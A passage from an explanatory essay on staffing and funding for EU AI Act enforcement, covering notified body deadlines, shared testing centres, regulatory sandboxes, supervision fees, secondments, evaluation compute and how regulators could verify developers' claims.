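| 27 January 2028 | The temporary permission ends |
| 2 August 2028 | The requirements for regulated products begin to apply |

The temporary permission ends six months before the requirements begin. It will help manufacturers who want an early certificate, but many companies wait until a deadline is close. If Kestrin, the imaginary Danish maker of X-ray software, planned to use a notified body that was still waiting for its designation in February 2028, that body could no longer assess Kestrin's AI. Kestrin would have to wait for the designation or join the queue at another notified body.

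The single application should save time where the two laws require the same evidence, such as proof that an assessor is independent of manufacturers. But it will not increase the number of people who know how to test a neural network. If ten notified bodies compete for the same five experts, processing their applications faster will only mean they face the shortage sooner.

A bottleneck in conformity assessment would mainly delay products, because notified bodies don't certify frontier models. The greater danger for safety is that legislators might respond by weakening the assessment or postponing it again.

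### Could authorities share their testing?

Few countries need a full team every week to test AI agents, so sharing one makes sense. Article 84 of the AI Act requires the Commission to designate at least one EU testing support centre, which would test products for market surveillance authorities and give them independent technical advice. If an Estonian inspector suspected that a recruitment tool was easy to manipulate, such a centre could try to manipulate it and report the results.

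The main objection to a shared centre is that it can itself become a bottleneck. Twenty-seven authorities might send it urgent cases in the same month, and someone would have to decide which to handle first. Inspectors would still need to know enough to ask the right questions and understand the answers.

According to the European Commission (2026), ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre plan to build a secure platform for testing AI for cybersecurity, including in simulated environments. Its stated purpose is to help operators in sectors such as energy, finance and health use AI safely. The AI Office could perhaps reuse the simulations to check a developer's claims about hacking, but that would be a different task and require stricter secrecy.

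Countries may also run a joint sandbox. Ahern thinks this could be particularly useful for those with few resources or little experience, but in 2025 she found no sign that any country planned to do it. She also found few encouraging examples of cross-border financial sandboxes. Each additional country brings its own regulators and often another language, which could use up much of the staff time that sharing was meant to save.

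### Should companies pay, and could they lend staff?

Fees would give authorities money that they didn't have to compete for in public budgets. The Commission already charges very large online platforms a yearly fee for their supervision under the Digital Services Act, and it could propose a similar fee for providers of models with systemic risk. An authority that depended on fees might become too attentive to the companies that paid them. That risk depends partly on how the payments are arranged. Pollution auditors in Gujarat, for example, became more honest under reforms that included a fixed payment from a central fund. A compulsory fee set by law would be closer to that arrangement than to a company choosing and paying its own evaluator. It should still exempt small developers, for whom even a moderate charge could be a burden.

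Team-NB instead proposes reimbursing or compensating notified bodies for their rising costs. That could keep certificates affordable for small manufacturers. But notified bodies already charge for their work, so taxpayers would be covering a cost that the makers of high-risk products could reasonably pay. The association also suggests relying more on existing designations, because notified bodies already certify products that contain AI. This would be cheaper, but a body can be excellent at judging medical evidence and still have nobody who can tell whether test images were in a model's training data.

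Secondments would bring in experience quickly. A national authority, a university or the British institute could lend the AI Office a specialist for a year. But if the specialist came from another European authority, that authority would lose expertise and the EU as a whole would gain none. Someone from a frontier developer would know where to look for weak evidence. However, they could learn a competitor's secrets or hesitate to criticise a future employer. They could safely teach testing methods, but should not work on a case against any developer.

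### Would more computing power help?

More informative evaluations usually require more resources. They may need more time, data or computing power, or access to sensitive systems. Researchers from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre describe this trade-off in a paper on proportionate evaluations, which the European Commission summarises.

For a closed model, the AI Office can require the provider to supply enough computing capacity for the evaluation, which shifts part of the cost to the provider. The office needs its own computers for other work, such as training an open model further to see what an attacker could bring out. Using its own machines also keeps the tests secret. But computing power would be a poor first purchase if the office had nobody free to design the tests or read the results. One run of an agent can produce hundreds of pages of actions, and automated grading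 may make mistakes. The sixth contract in the €9 million tender sensibly combines cloud infrastructure with software and methods.

### Who should verify what developers claim?

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain ask the EU in a November 2026 open letter to build its own capacity to verify developers' claims, such as those about evaluation results and the use of computing power. According to Uuk, the signatories also argue that their proposals would benefit European companies.

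To verify an evaluation, the AI Office needs specialists who can repeat the test and try harder than the company did. To verify how much computation went into a model, it instead needs engineers who can compare training logs with electricity use and data centre records. The second check is narrower and probably cheaper. It could expose a company that had falsely reported a model as below the threshold of 10^25 operations, but it would not show how dangerous the model was.

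The signatories campaign for strict enforcement, but their central point does not depend on whether the Act requires too much or too little. A regulator that can only read companies' accounts of themselves will sometimes believe false accounts or distrust true ones. When it distrusts a true account, an honest company has to answer more questions and wait longer.

Other Europeans want public money to go elsewhere. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter of 15 October from a coalition of entrepreneurs and scientists, calls for simpler rules and more investment in AI, and warns that Europe is competing with a fraction of its rivals' capital and computing power. Simpler rules could mean that authorities need fewer staff, for example if manufacturers no longer had to prove the same thing under two laws. But some of the delays companies complain about come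 from having too few people to write standards, designate assessors or answer questions, and cutting the budgets for that work would make the delays worse.

The EU is negotiating its budget for 2028 to 2034, and The54 warns that anything left out of it will not exist before 2035. Technopolis's contract ends in 2028, and FAR.AI's three years of work will finish soon afterwards. Unless the new budget pays for successors or permanent staff, the AI Office could lose much of its outside help just as the requirements for regulated products begin to apply.
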